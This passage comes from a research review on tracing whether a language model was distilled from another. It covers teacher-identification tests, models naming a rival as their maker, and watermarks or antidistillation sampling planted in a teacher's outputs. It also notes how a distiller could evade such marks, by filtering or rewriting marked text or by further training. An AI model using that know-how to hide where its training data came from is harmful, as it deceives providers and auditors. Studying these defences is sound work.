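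DistillDetect did better on R1's public students when the threshold came from R1's other students. It accepted R1 as the teacher for six of the seven, and when R1 was taken off the list, it accepted none of the other candidates. When Jang and colleagues ran a version of this test on their own 19 mathematics students, it accepted the right teacher for 11 and a wrong one for three.

### Choosing the earlier version

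DistillDetect's accuracy depends on its reference model. Rawat and colleagues tried four references for students built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. An older, larger instruction-following Llama worked as well as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct itself. Two Llama models with only pretraining worked when the teacher was Llama 3.3 but never identified GPT-OSS. A pretrained reference probably fails because the shift then includes what the student learned from instruction training as well as what it learned from its teacher.

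A reference model that has already learned from the same teacher is even worse. Suppose a company distils R1 into its model, releases it, and later improves it with reinforcement learning. The loss on R1's text might be 1.4 before distillation, 0.9 in the first release and 0.9 in the second. The second release has then shifted by 0.5 towards R1 relative to the original model, but not at all relative to the first release. If the first release is the reference, the ranking of candidate teachers depends on whatever the later training changed.

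Jang and colleagues tested this on the twelve descendants of R1's students. DistillDetect had matched SCOUT's perfect score on mathematics prompts when its reference was the model from before the distillation. When the reference was the already distilled parent, it identified R1 for only three of the twelve on each of the two sets. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of reference they have, because few companies disclose what each release was trained on. If a company distilled the same competitor in every generation, there might be no clean reference.

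Even with a clean reference, DistillDetect did poorly on the conversation prompts of the SCOUT comparison, and on one of the two sets it did worse as Jang and colleagues added prompts. Random error would shrink with more prompts, so the method must have been consistently biased towards other candidates. Rawat and colleagues had tested it only with mathematics and programming prompts.

### Unusual characters in o1's text

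Rawat and colleagues also found a clue specific to two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, which use unusually many characters outside ASCII. ASCII is a standard set of 128 characters that covers English letters, digits and basic punctuation. Unicode has more than 140,000 characters, including bullets and mathematical symbols.

The test takes o1's answers and prepares two copies. One keeps the characters as they are, and the other replaces each non-ASCII character with its code, so that a bullet becomes \u2022. A student that has learned from o1 should have become more likely to write the characters but not the codes. If L is the student's loss minus the reference's loss, the measure is

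Δ = L_ASCII − L_Unicode

and a positive value suggests that the student has picked up o1's characters.

Rawat and colleagues trained four students on o1's answers to 1,000 questions, including the reasoning summaries OpenAI provides. The students' gaps were between 0.057 and 0.073. Nine Llama and Gemma models with no suspected link to o1 served as controls, and most of their gaps were close to zero. Three of the Gemma 3 models had statistically significant gaps, the largest 0.037. Statistical significance alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model was trained on o1's outputs, though every student had a larger gap than every control.

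For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 0.94, about 13 times the largest among the four students. It is hard to read this as 13 times as much evidence, because the choice of reference can account for a large part of the gap. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.83 when the reference was GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, and 0.32 when it was the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. R1's reference, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, was also an older model. None of the controls was a reasoning model, so the test cannot distinguish o1's influence from a habit that reasoning models may share. Rawat and colleagues call it a cue rather than standalone evidence.

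### Models with unknown teachers

They also ran DistillDetect on three models whose teacher, if any, is not publicly known. One was Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Alibaba released a preview in November 2024 and the finished model in March 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in between. With the preview as the reference, R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both sets of prompts. The dates are consistent with Alibaba having trained the finished model on R1's outputs.

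For R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. This result is weak because the reference was a poor match and o1's full reasoning is hidden. One of the paper's six authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but the code is public, so others can repeat the test.

The third case, GPT-OSS, shows that a ranking can mislead. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, the best matches for this OpenAI model were R1 and the QwQ preview. Rawat and colleagues point out that both may have been influenced by o1, which is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. The score also doesn't show which model learned from the other, so a model's student can rank as highly as its teacher. Rawat and colleagues leave open which model the method would identify if one model wrote the training data and another rewrote it.

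### Testing a single suspected teacher

A provider that suspects one particular company needs no list of candidates, but it does need to know how often a model not trained on its outputs would show evidence as strong as the suspect's model does. *Poster*, a preliminary study by Chen and Du (2026), estimates that rate by training stand-ins, known as shadow models. Chen and Du trained 50 copies of Llama 3.2 3B on the reasoning of a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, without the teacher.

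For each question, they measure how probable the suspect makes the teacher's reasoning and ask whether that value is more typical of the first group or the second. If g_i is the suspect's average log-probability on question i, then

λ_i = ln [ p(g_i | distilled) / p(g_i | independent) ]

and the total Λ is the sum of λ_i over all 500 questions.

A single question barely distinguishes a distilled model from an independent one. The AUC, the chance that a distilled model scores higher than an independent one, was 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the two groups' means are about 0.63 standard deviations apart. Adding up the scores from 500 independent questions would multiply that separation by √500, to about 14 standard deviations. Questions put to the same model are not fully independent, but the totals still separated the two groups completely, with an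 AUC of 1.

Chen and Du turn the total into a p-value by counting the independent shadow models that score at least as high as the suspect:

p = (1 + count) / (M + 1)

With M = 50 shadow models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. A provider would need 999 independent shadow models to reach a p-value of 0.001, which would be very expensive if the suspect model were a large commercial one.

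The test assumes that the provider has identified the suspect's queries in its logs and that the shadow models were trained the same way as the suspect. The independent models in the experiment all learned from reference answers, not from another teacher's reasoning, so the result does not show that the test can tell a student of Qwen from a student of another model, such as GPT-OSS. When Chen and Du trained suspects on a paraphrase of the teacher's reasoning, the test still flagged them at the 5% level, but their scores fell between those of the independent models and those of the models trained on the original reasoning.

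*Distillation Lineage Inspector* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also checks one hypothesised teacher. According to Jang and colleagues, the method can work from text alone, but the investigator still has to distil shadow models and train a separate auditor model.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method for identifying the teacher of an image model. For classifiers, the method uses the student's weights to generate artificial images that the student classifies with confidence. It then shows these images to each candidate teacher and picks the teacher whose answers are closest to the student's. For models that generate pictures, it leaves the prompt empty and compares the results. The method improved accuracy over the best alternative by 59.6% and 71.2% on two image-classification datasets and by 20% on picture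 generation. Shi, Zheng and colleagues did not test language models, and generating inputs that expose a language model's teacher would be a separate problem.

### Testing for particular questions

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, try to determine whether a question was in the student's distillation data. The investigator has the question but not the teacher's answer. The student's perplexity on the question alone does not help, with an AUC of 0.43 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

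Zhang and colleagues therefore look at the student's own answer. Students tend to answer familiar questions with near-certainty, giving many tokens a probability close to 1. The score, called token probability deviation, averages the shortfalls from 1 over the first 300 tokens:

score = (1/E) Σ_i (1 − p_i)^0.6

where E is the number of tokens with a probability below 1. Two tokens at 0.99 and 0.9 give a score of 0.16, and two at 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.46. The lower score points to a familiar question.

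The test had an AUC of 0.92 on the Qwen model trained on the s1 data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unfamiliar questions, it caught 47% of the familiar ones. It did much worse on the same model trained on s1.1, with an AUC of 0.65, although that dataset differs mainly in taking its reasoning from R1 instead of Gemini. A provider could use such a test to check whether a student was trained on questions from its logs. The test would not show which teacher answered them, since two companies can put the same public problems to different teachers.

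### What each test requires

| Method | From the suspected student | From the teacher | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistillDetect, Rawat and colleagues | Probabilities for any given text | Text, with reasoning if the student learned from it | A version of the student from before the distillation | Best match among candidates |
| Shadow models, Chen and Du | Probabilities, or its likeliest next token at each step | Reasoning traces | The suspect's queries and many trained shadow models | A p-value for one teacher |
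| Image models, Shi and colleagues | Weights | Outputs through an API | None | Best match among candidates |
| Token probability deviation, Zhang and colleagues | Probabilities of its own answers | Nothing | The questions to check | Whether a question was in the data |
| SCOUT, Jang and colleagues | Text | Text | A pool of other candidates | Best match, or no match |

Only the provider could run Chen and Du's test as they describe it, because nobody else has the suspect's queries. Outsiders with enough hardware can run DistillDetect on an open-weight suspect. Rawat and colleagues needed eight Nvidia H200 processors to run DeepSeek-R1.

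## Why shared wording can mislead

Distillation is only one reason a model's text or token probabilities may resemble another's. Text written by Claude or GPT can also enter a developer's training data without the developer using either model.

### Model-written text on the web

Pretraining data contains much text about chatbots and by chatbots. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a set of experiments published on the forum LessWrong, counts 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek in the pretraining text of OLMo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of these are presumably from people writing about the products. But an earlier collection, Dolma, also includes conversations with chatbots, including one in which Claude explains why someone might be interested in Claude. From enough text like this, a model can learn how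 Claude writes and that a writer with this style is called Claude.

Training data can also include chatbot output that isn't labelled as such. Kobak and colleagues found that chatbots had processed many biomedical abstracts, so a model pretrained on recent biomedical papers is exposed to ChatGPT's vocabulary in articles published under scientists' names.

Dates can sometimes help show where a shared phrase came from. Users were complaining about Claude's "load-bearing" in April 2026. If a suspected student's pretraining text ended well before then, its heavy use of the phrase probably came from later training data, which developers choose more deliberately. Outsiders can rarely check this with confidence, because many developers don't say when their data ends.

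### Datasets made with other models

Developers also train on public datasets that other people made with language models. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced these connections with ModSleuth, a program that uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read the papers, dataset descriptions and training code behind a model, then does the same for every model and dataset it finds there. They applied it to four unusually well-documented models: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. It found 1,060 dependencies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 confirmed in a separate check against the cited documents. Some chains were eight steps long, and more than three-quarters of the dependencies came from outside the organisation that built the model.

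The main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a model that writes research reports, names OpenAI's models as the source of the training data. An appendix also mentions records from ScholarQA, another system from the same institute, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Claude's writing therefore probably entered DR Tulu's training data indirectly. An investigator who found traces of Claude in DR Tulu's output could correctly identify their source but wrongly infer that anyone had set out to copy Claude.

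Other connections between models would affect wording much less. SmolLM3's training data included a collection of mathematical web pages chosen by a small classifier, which had learned from Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational each page was. Llama influenced the choice of pages but wrote none of them. In several cases, Adhikesaven and colleagues found connections that the models' developers did not know about, so a company that denies using a rival's outputs may be sincere but mistaken.

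The four models are a small sample from unusually open developers, and ModSleuth finds only what people have documented. Adhikesaven and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a lower bound. The study cannot show how much data made with Claude or GPT reached Moonshot or DeepSeek, or how it got there.

Bought data raises the same problem and is less well documented, since a contractor may have used a chatbot to write the examples it sells. Datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source also circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A developer who trains on one of these has distilled Claude in the technical sense, but may never have dealt with Anthropic and may not know whether whoever collected the text broke Anthropic's terms.

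### Shared ancestors and shared tastes

Two models can share phrases because both learned from a third. This is likely to be common, since developers rely on a few models to make their training data. Adhikesaven and colleagues counted how often developers used each model to write, rewrite, filter or judge training examples. They found 70 uses of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 43 of DeepSeek-R1 and 36 of Llama 3.3 70B. Wording common in R1's outputs could therefore appear in many models whose developers never used one another's outputs. If R1 learned that wording from OpenAI's o1, as some of the evidence from token probabilities suggests, those models would also resemble o1.

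A shared judge can also lead models to similar wording without supplying any text. Qwen3-32B scored some Olmo 3 models' answers to questions without checkable solutions, and the reward model for Nemotron 3 Super was built on a larger Qwen3. These models all learned to write what a Qwen model rates highly. Human raters could likewise push competing models towards the same words if they share the slight preference for "AI" vocabulary that Juzek and Ward measured, though nobody has shown that raters at different companies share it.

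There is some evidence that similar training goals produce similar characters. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports the results of personality questionnaires given to several models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on seven of eight traits. GLM 5.2, from another Chinese developer, matched Sonnet almost as well. The paper attributes this to many companies aiming for the same general type, the well-behaved assistant. The evidence is weak because distillation from Claude could also explain the similarity, and because the questionnaires measure character, not wording.

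People may also use a model's phrases in text they write themselves. The blogger cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, observes that phrases hardly anyone used before Claude now appear everywhere, and wonders whether readers of Claude's prose have picked them up. If they have, a developer who removed all model-written text from a training set would still leave some of Claude's habits in it. This is a conjecture, since the phrases would also spread across the web if people were just pasting in Claude's answers.

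### How much a shared phrase is worth

A likelihood ratio shows how much these other routes weaken the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if distillation took place, divided by its probability if it did not.

Suppose a sample of a model's writing contains an unusual phrase 3 times. A student of the suspected teacher would use the phrase 2 times on average in a sample of that length, and a model with no link to the teacher would use it 0.1 times. If the uses occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing k uses when the expected number is λ:

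P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The probability of 3 uses is about 0.18 for the student and 0.00015 for the unrelated model. The likelihood ratio is

(2 / 0.1)³ · e^(−(2 − 0.1)) = 8,000 × 0.15 ≈ 1,200

Now suppose the phrase has spread across the web, and a model trained on recent web text would use it once on average without any distillation. The probability of 3 uses by such a model is 0.061, and the ratio becomes

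(2 / 1)³ · e^(−(2 − 1)) = 8 × 0.37 ≈ 3

An investigator who thought distillation 10% likely before seeing the sample should now think it 99% likely in the first case and 25% likely in the second. The text and the prediction for a distilled model are the same in both cases. The results differ because the investigator's choice of comparison changes how an undistilled model is expected to behave.

The right comparison is a model with no link to the teacher but with similar training data from the same period, tested on the same kind of writing in the same language. Such models are hard to find. Older models were trained on less chatbot text, so they probably use a given phrase less often than an undistilled 2026 model would. Recent models may have been trained on the teacher's outputs, directly or through a dataset, in which case they would use it more often.

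Choosing the phrase after reading the text exaggerates the evidence further. If an undistilled model uses each of 1,000 phrases typical of a teacher once on average, about 80 of them would appear 3 times or more by chance alone. Someone who searched for matches could then publish only the most striking ones. It is fairer to fix the list of phrases in advance and report both those that match and those that don't.

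It is also a mistake to multiply the ratios for many phrases as if each were separate evidence. Suppose every model distilled from Claude uses ten of its favourite phrases. Suppose also that one undistilled model in ten has absorbed Claude's whole style from the web and uses all ten, while the other nine use none. Each phrase has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1, or 10, and multiplying the ten ratios gives ten billion. But the phrases always occur together, so the probability that an undistilled model uses all ten is still one in ten, and the correct ratio for the whole set is 10.

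Real phrases are less tightly linked than this, so a second phrase usually adds some evidence. To find out how much, an investigator would have to measure how often the phrases occur together in models unrelated to the teacher.

### Models that give a rival's name

A model has no record of who made it. The name it gives comes from its training text, from examples its developer added to teach it a name, or from a system prompt, an instruction that a company places before the user's message, usually out of sight. So when a model calls itself by a competitor's name, that does not prove it was trained on the competitor's outputs, though many people take it as a confession.

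System prompts strongly affect what a model calls itself. In the experiments on Claude's persona, researchers used them to tell seven models that they were other models, and in 29 of 38 combinations the model accepted the new name at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten runs. Researchers who survey what models call themselves therefore have to exclude services that add hidden instructions, which they detect by checking whether the service counts more tokens than the user sent.

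*Who do LLMs self identify as* describes a survey that took this precaution with 190 models. Each model answered eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", five times in each of eight languages, for 320 answers. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. In an earlier survey of 102 models, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave another model's name in 77% of its answers and Kimi K2.5 in 39%.

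Repeatedly giving the same wrong name is more informative than a single mistake. When three versions of Kimi K2 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but spread them over more than a dozen names, which looks more like a model that never learned a name. Even a consistent wrong name can have more than one cause, as the OLMo 3 experiments show.

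The researchers asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, before any fine-tuning. It called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers and Claude in 4.0%. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 everyday questions with answers written by people, after removing any that mentioned AI models or companies. The share of GPT answers rose to 45.5%. This training set contained no GPT outputs, so the training must have drawn out an association the model had already learned from the web.

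They also fine-tuned the original model on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to the same questions, again with all names removed. The model called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on the human answers. A version trained on GPT-4o's answers called itself GPT 70.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the style of the answers was enough to bring back the name associated with it in pretraining. When they reworded Claude's answers in a crude, clipped style, the effect nearly disappeared in two of the three models they tested.

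In these experiments, removing the teacher's name from the training data did not prevent the model from giving that name. This weakens an argument sometimes made by defenders of an accused company, who say that a model that gives the name is unlikely to be distilled because a real distiller would have replaced it in the data. Training on 1,000 answers was enough for a model to give the name, so accusers can't infer from the name that a company trained on millions of a rival's answers. The researchers ran each experiment only once and consider a model's own account of its identity weak evidence of distillation.

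### Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026. Within hours, users reported that it called itself Qwen, Alibaba's model, when they asked it in Chinese what model it was. One Chinese commentator took this as proof that Anthropic had distilled Qwen. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, reviewed the reports and thought two other explanations more likely. Qwen's outputs, including its self-introductions, are common on the Chinese internet, so a short question in Chinese about Claude's identity may prompt it to give the answer that most often follows such questions there. Some users may also have bought access to "Claude" from resellers who sent their questions to Qwen instead to save money.

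Resellers can't be the whole explanation, because the survey of 190 models found that Opus 4.8 gave wrong names about as often through Anthropic's own API as through OpenRouter or Amazon. The survey also found that it gave them only to questions in Chinese. This difference between languages fits contamination well, since Chinese web text would associate an assistant with a different name than English text does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also called itself ChatGPT or DeepSeek in Chinese.

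Gjorgjievski also argues that distillation would probably produce the same mistake every time, whereas Opus 4.8 gave different names on different occasions. That argument is weaker, because the OLMo 3 model had certainly trained on Claude's answers and still called itself Claude only about half the time. Public evidence doesn't rule out that Anthropic used some Qwen text, but only the name suggests that it did.

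### Kimi K3 and Claude

Kimi K3 is the best-known case of a model calling itself by another model's name. In July 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers, or about 15%. Greenblatt asked a Qwen model and a GPT model the same questions, and neither called itself Claude in 48 attempts.

These controls make the result more informative than a screenshot, because Qwen's developers presumably trained on much of the same web. But zero in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that most of K3's Claude answers came from a single wording of the question, so the 48 answers amount to far fewer than 48 independent observations. The control models may also have had more thorough training in their own names.

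In that study's own test on July 17, K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 answers. When the researchers repeated the test on July 20, it did so in none of 40. They suspect that Moonshot changed something on its servers. A figure for how often K3 calls itself Claude is therefore meaningful only with the date of the test and the wording of the question.

Greenblatt found a more specific clue by writing the beginning of K3's answer and letting the model finish it. K3 then produced dated product codes for Claude models, such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which the Claude models themselves never give as their own name. Ordinary Claude conversations would not teach a model these codes, which suggests that K3 trained on text labelled with them, such as API records. But the codes also appear in public documentation and software, and someone other than Moonshot could have produced a labelled dataset,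 so the codes are better evidence that Claude-related data reached K3 than of who collected it.

K3's style links it to Claude less clearly than the name it gives itself does. In tests where a lie would earn a reward, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its responses, K3 in 11% and GPT-5.2 in none. K3 used em dashes in 95% of its responses and GPT-5.2 in 92%, while Sonnet used none. Greenblatt likewise found K3's hidden reasoning closer to that of OpenAI's models, though its statements about values read more like Claude's. The comparison doesn't rule out that K3 learned from Claude, because the researchers picked these markers by hand for one kind of conversation, and cmart thinks K3's prose sounds clearly like Claude's.

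Reminders not to name OpenAI as its maker also appeared in K3's reasoning three times as often as reminders about Anthropic. Developers have known since the first chatbots that new models tend to call themselves ChatGPT, and they may train against it. If Moonshot did so, the absence of ChatGPT's name from K3's answers is weak evidence that K3 saw little ChatGPT text, and Claude's name may appear partly because Moonshot made less effort to remove it.

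When Kimi appears to call itself Claude, another possible explanation is that Claude wrote the answer. Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations to Claude and used its responses as training data, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the report behind the allegation, covers December 2025 to August 2026, which includes the weeks of the K3 tests. If some of the tested answers came from Claude in this way, their wording would identify the model that wrote them but would not be evidence of how K3 was trained. No one has shown that this happened, and researchers quoted in July by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, disputed that there was any evidence of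 distillation.

### When no trace remains

The opposite error is to conclude from a negative test that a developer used none of a rival's outputs. In the example of the unusual phrase, suppose the sample contains no uses. The probability of this is 0.14 for a student expected to use the phrase twice and 0.90 for an unrelated model expected to use it 0.1 times. The likelihood ratio is about 0.15, which is moderate evidence against distillation. But if later training could have cut the student's expected uses to 0.2, the probability of seeing none rises to 0.82 and the ratio to 0.9, so the phrase's absence is almost no evidence.

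Checking what a model calls itself produces many such false negatives. Training OLMo 3 on answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on the name it gave, although it was trained on them just as it was on Claude's. The researchers think GPT-5.5 writes too differently from the ChatGPT text that dominates the web for OLMo 3 to associate the two. Training a model to give its own name can also hide the effect. Versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 with only pretraining changed the names they gave far more readily than the finished assistants did.

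A test can also miss the source because of the questions it uses. Jang and colleagues tested the two small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, using one set of conversation prompts. The part-of-speech classifier, both commercial judges and the token-probability method all failed to identify R1 as the source of either model. The models had no further training that could have removed the evidence, and SCOUT found it with the same prompts.

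In other cases, even a better method will not help. Training on a second teacher's outputs can hide the first teacher, as it did in the SCOUT experiments. When a rival's model only filters data or scores answers, Adhikesaven and colleagues expect it to leave little or no trace in the finished model. A test that finds nothing can therefore support a company's denial only to the extent that the same test has identified the teacher of students with a similar training history.

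An accuser also cannot treat the missing evidence as a sign of concealment, since a model never trained on the teacher's outputs would lack that evidence too. The developer's training records could settle some cases but not all, because they may describe a dataset without identifying the model that wrote it.

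## Marks planted in the teacher's outputs

An investigator who relies on a model's natural style must estimate how often an unrelated model would write the same way, and few models are suitable for comparison. A provider can avoid this problem by planting in its model's outputs a pattern that no other developer has reason to produce. If the provider picks the pattern at random, it can calculate how often an unrelated model would match it by chance.

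### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described the scheme that much later work builds on in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks a token, a program uses the preceding token and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The split changes from token to token, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The program then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.

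In the earlier example, "crucial", "central" and "major" had probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If only "central" is green and δ is 2, the probabilities become 26%, 71% and 4%. A reader wouldn't notice the change, because "central" also fits. When only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", its score is so far above the others that the boost changes almost nothing. The mark is therefore faint in predictable text, such as passages the model has memorised.

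To find the mark, an investigator needs the key but not the model. The investigator recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. If γ is the green share of the vocabulary, and a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(T γ (1 − γ))

With γ at 0.25, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 250 green ones, with a standard deviation of √187.5, or about 13.7. A text with 300 green tokens has a z of 50 / 13.7, or about 3.65, and an unmarked text would score at least that high about 13 times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call a text marked only if z exceeds 4, which wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. At this length, a text needs at least 305 green tokens to exceed that threshold.

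Detection depends as much on the length of the text as on the strength of the mark, so an investigator who collects enough text can detect even a very weak mark. A text that is 30% green has a z of only 1.2 at 100 tokens but 11.5 at 10,000.

### How a student inherits the mark

The green-list test shows which model wrote a text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues asked in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) whether the test could also show what a model was trained on. They call a watermark radioactive if training on marked text leaves a detectable trace in the student.

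The trace is weak because the student can't learn a general rule. The green list that follows one pair of words is unrelated to the list that follows any other pair. The student learns only that certain words follow certain pairs a little more often, so the mark appears mainly in contexts like those in its training data, and the investigator has to recreate them. If the student is open-weight, the investigator can run the teacher's marked text through it and check whether it predicts green tokens at each point. If the student is closed, the investigator can ask it the kinds of question the teacher answered and test the replies for the mark.

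Sander and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned Llama 1 7B on sets in which 0% to 100% of the pairs carried the mark. The table shows how much marked data the tests needed. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong from a model that never trained on marked text.

| Access to the student | Provider doesn't know which texts the student used | Provider kept the texts it supplied |
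|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked |
| Text only | p below 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |

The text-only test scored 600,000 tokens, which takes about 10,000 queries. The questions contain marked text, so a student that repeats phrases from them can wrongly appear to have trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues counted those repeated phrases, the test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for students that had never done so. Excluding the repeated phrases raised the average to about 0.4, close to the 0.5 expected from a valid test.

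The mark can also fade. For a student whose first training set was 10% marked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the evidence of the mark, raising the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that students lose a learned watermark when they train further on normal text, and that they need many more examples to learn subtler watermarks.

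Marks transfer less well through text than through probabilities. *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a teacher trained to shift the probabilities of 256 chosen tokens whenever particular neurons are active. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities clearly showed this mark. For a student trained only on the teacher's text, as students of closed models usually are, the tests gave p-values of 0.012 and 0.035, which did not meet the threshold the experimenters had set.

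### Choosing the words a student will absorb

The green-list scheme gives every green token the same boost, including words from which a student would learn little. In February 2026, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, proposed boosting the tokens that would do most to make a student favour green ones. A provider doesn't know what model the distiller is training, so it uses a small proxy model in the student's place. If q_t is the proxy's probability for token t, and L is its total probability for all green tokens, the adjustment to the token's score is proportional to

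Δ_t = q_t (g_t − L)

where g_t is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Suppose the proxy gives "crucial", "central" and "major" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the last two are green, so that L is 0.33. The adjustment is then 0.16 for "central", 0.06 for "major" and −0.22 for "crucial". A green word that the proxy considers almost impossible gets almost no boost, so the teacher is less likely to write something odd.

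The formula measures how quickly L would rise if training increased the proxy's score for t. It assumes that training can move every token's score equally easily, which Xu and colleagues prove only for the case where just the proxy's final layer is trained.

To test a student, the provider averages the probability it gives to green tokens over n different contexts. If that average is ḡ, the p-value is at most

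p = exp(−2n (ḡ − γ)²)

If half the vocabulary is green and a student picks green tokens 51% of the time, a test would need about 58,000 contexts to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵. A few hundred long answers would provide enough, since nearly every position in an answer can serve as a context.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on school mathematics problems, open-ended dialogue and short programming tasks, with teachers of 7 billion parameters and students of 3 billion. They assumed that the provider did not have the student's training examples. In all three areas, their method left a stronger mark than the green list did for the same loss of answer quality. On the mathematics problems, at equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 for their method and 0.09 for the green list.

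A p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence for a public accusation. Xu and colleagues also trained 100 students on marked answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, with a text-only student unrelated to the proxy, their method caught 55% of marked students without flagging any unmarked one, and the green list caught 24%. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. The mark weakened as they mixed more unmarked answers into the training data, which matters because they expect providers to mark only answers to suspicious requests.

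### Marking how an answer is put together

*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) describes PROSE, a method that marks the structure of a model's concluding sentences rather than particular words. In an invented example, "Adding the two bills gives 72" and "Subtracting the rent leaves 15" have the same structure, in which an operation on some quantity produces a number. The model's owner keeps a private set of such templates for one subject and fine-tunes the model to use them when it answers questions on that subject. Half the fine-tuning examples are ordinary instructions without the mark, so that the model doesn't use the templates in everything it writes.

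To test a suspect, the owner asks it 100 new questions on the subject and has a language model judge how many conclusions match a template. Some will match by chance. From tests on unmarked models, the PROSE team put the chance rate at no more than 2.95% per answer. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 1 in 1,000, they set the threshold at

100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5

which they rounded up to 22 matches.

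They then distilled a marked 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 1,000 examples each time but varying the share of mathematics problems, the marked subject. When 50 of the examples (5%) were mathematics problems, 57 of the student's 100 answers matched. When none were, the test did not detect the mark. The marked model itself matched on 98 of 100 new mathematics problems and on none of 500 questions from five unrelated benchmarks.

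The mark therefore reveals distillation only if the distiller asked about the marked subject and the owner tests the student on it. A mark in mathematics answers, for example, would not expose a company that collected only programming answers. The evidence comes from small models. The mark must also stay secret, because a distiller who worked out the templates could filter or rewrite the matching sentences. Fine-tuning the marked model on four different datasets did not remove the mark, but those tests did not include a student distilled from it.

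### Making outputs worse to learn from

Other methods try to make distillation fail instead of detecting it afterwards. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, alter the teacher's choice of words so that training on them makes a student worse at a chosen task. The provider takes a proxy model and makes a copy whose parameters it has nudged slightly towards worse performance on, say, mathematics. It then favours tokens that the worse copy finds more likely than the original does. If p_T is the teacher's probability, p_P the proxy's and p_W the worse copy's, the teacher picks token t with a probability proportional to

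exp( (1/τ) ln p_T(t) + (λ/ε) [ln p_W(t) − ln p_P(t)] )

where τ is the temperature, λ sets the strength of the effect and ε is the size of the nudge. A student that learns to write these tokens moves in the same direction as the worse copy.

In one test, the teacher still answered 70% of problems correctly while its students did worse than they would have without distillation. Raising the sampling temperature until the text was equally useless for training cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

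A model can answer correctly and still show customers garbled reasoning. In one sample, from a setting at which the teacher was right 71% of the time, the model's reasoning about a painter's sales began by repeating "fiber" and included a claim that its main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, a type of software message. It then solved the problem correctly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows similar traces, one with random tokens and another with a single repeated character. A distiller would notice such text as easily as a customer would. The damage to the student may also be temporary. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found that at moderate strengths the effect largely vanished after the student went through later reinforcement learning. They think even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for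 a provider to accept.

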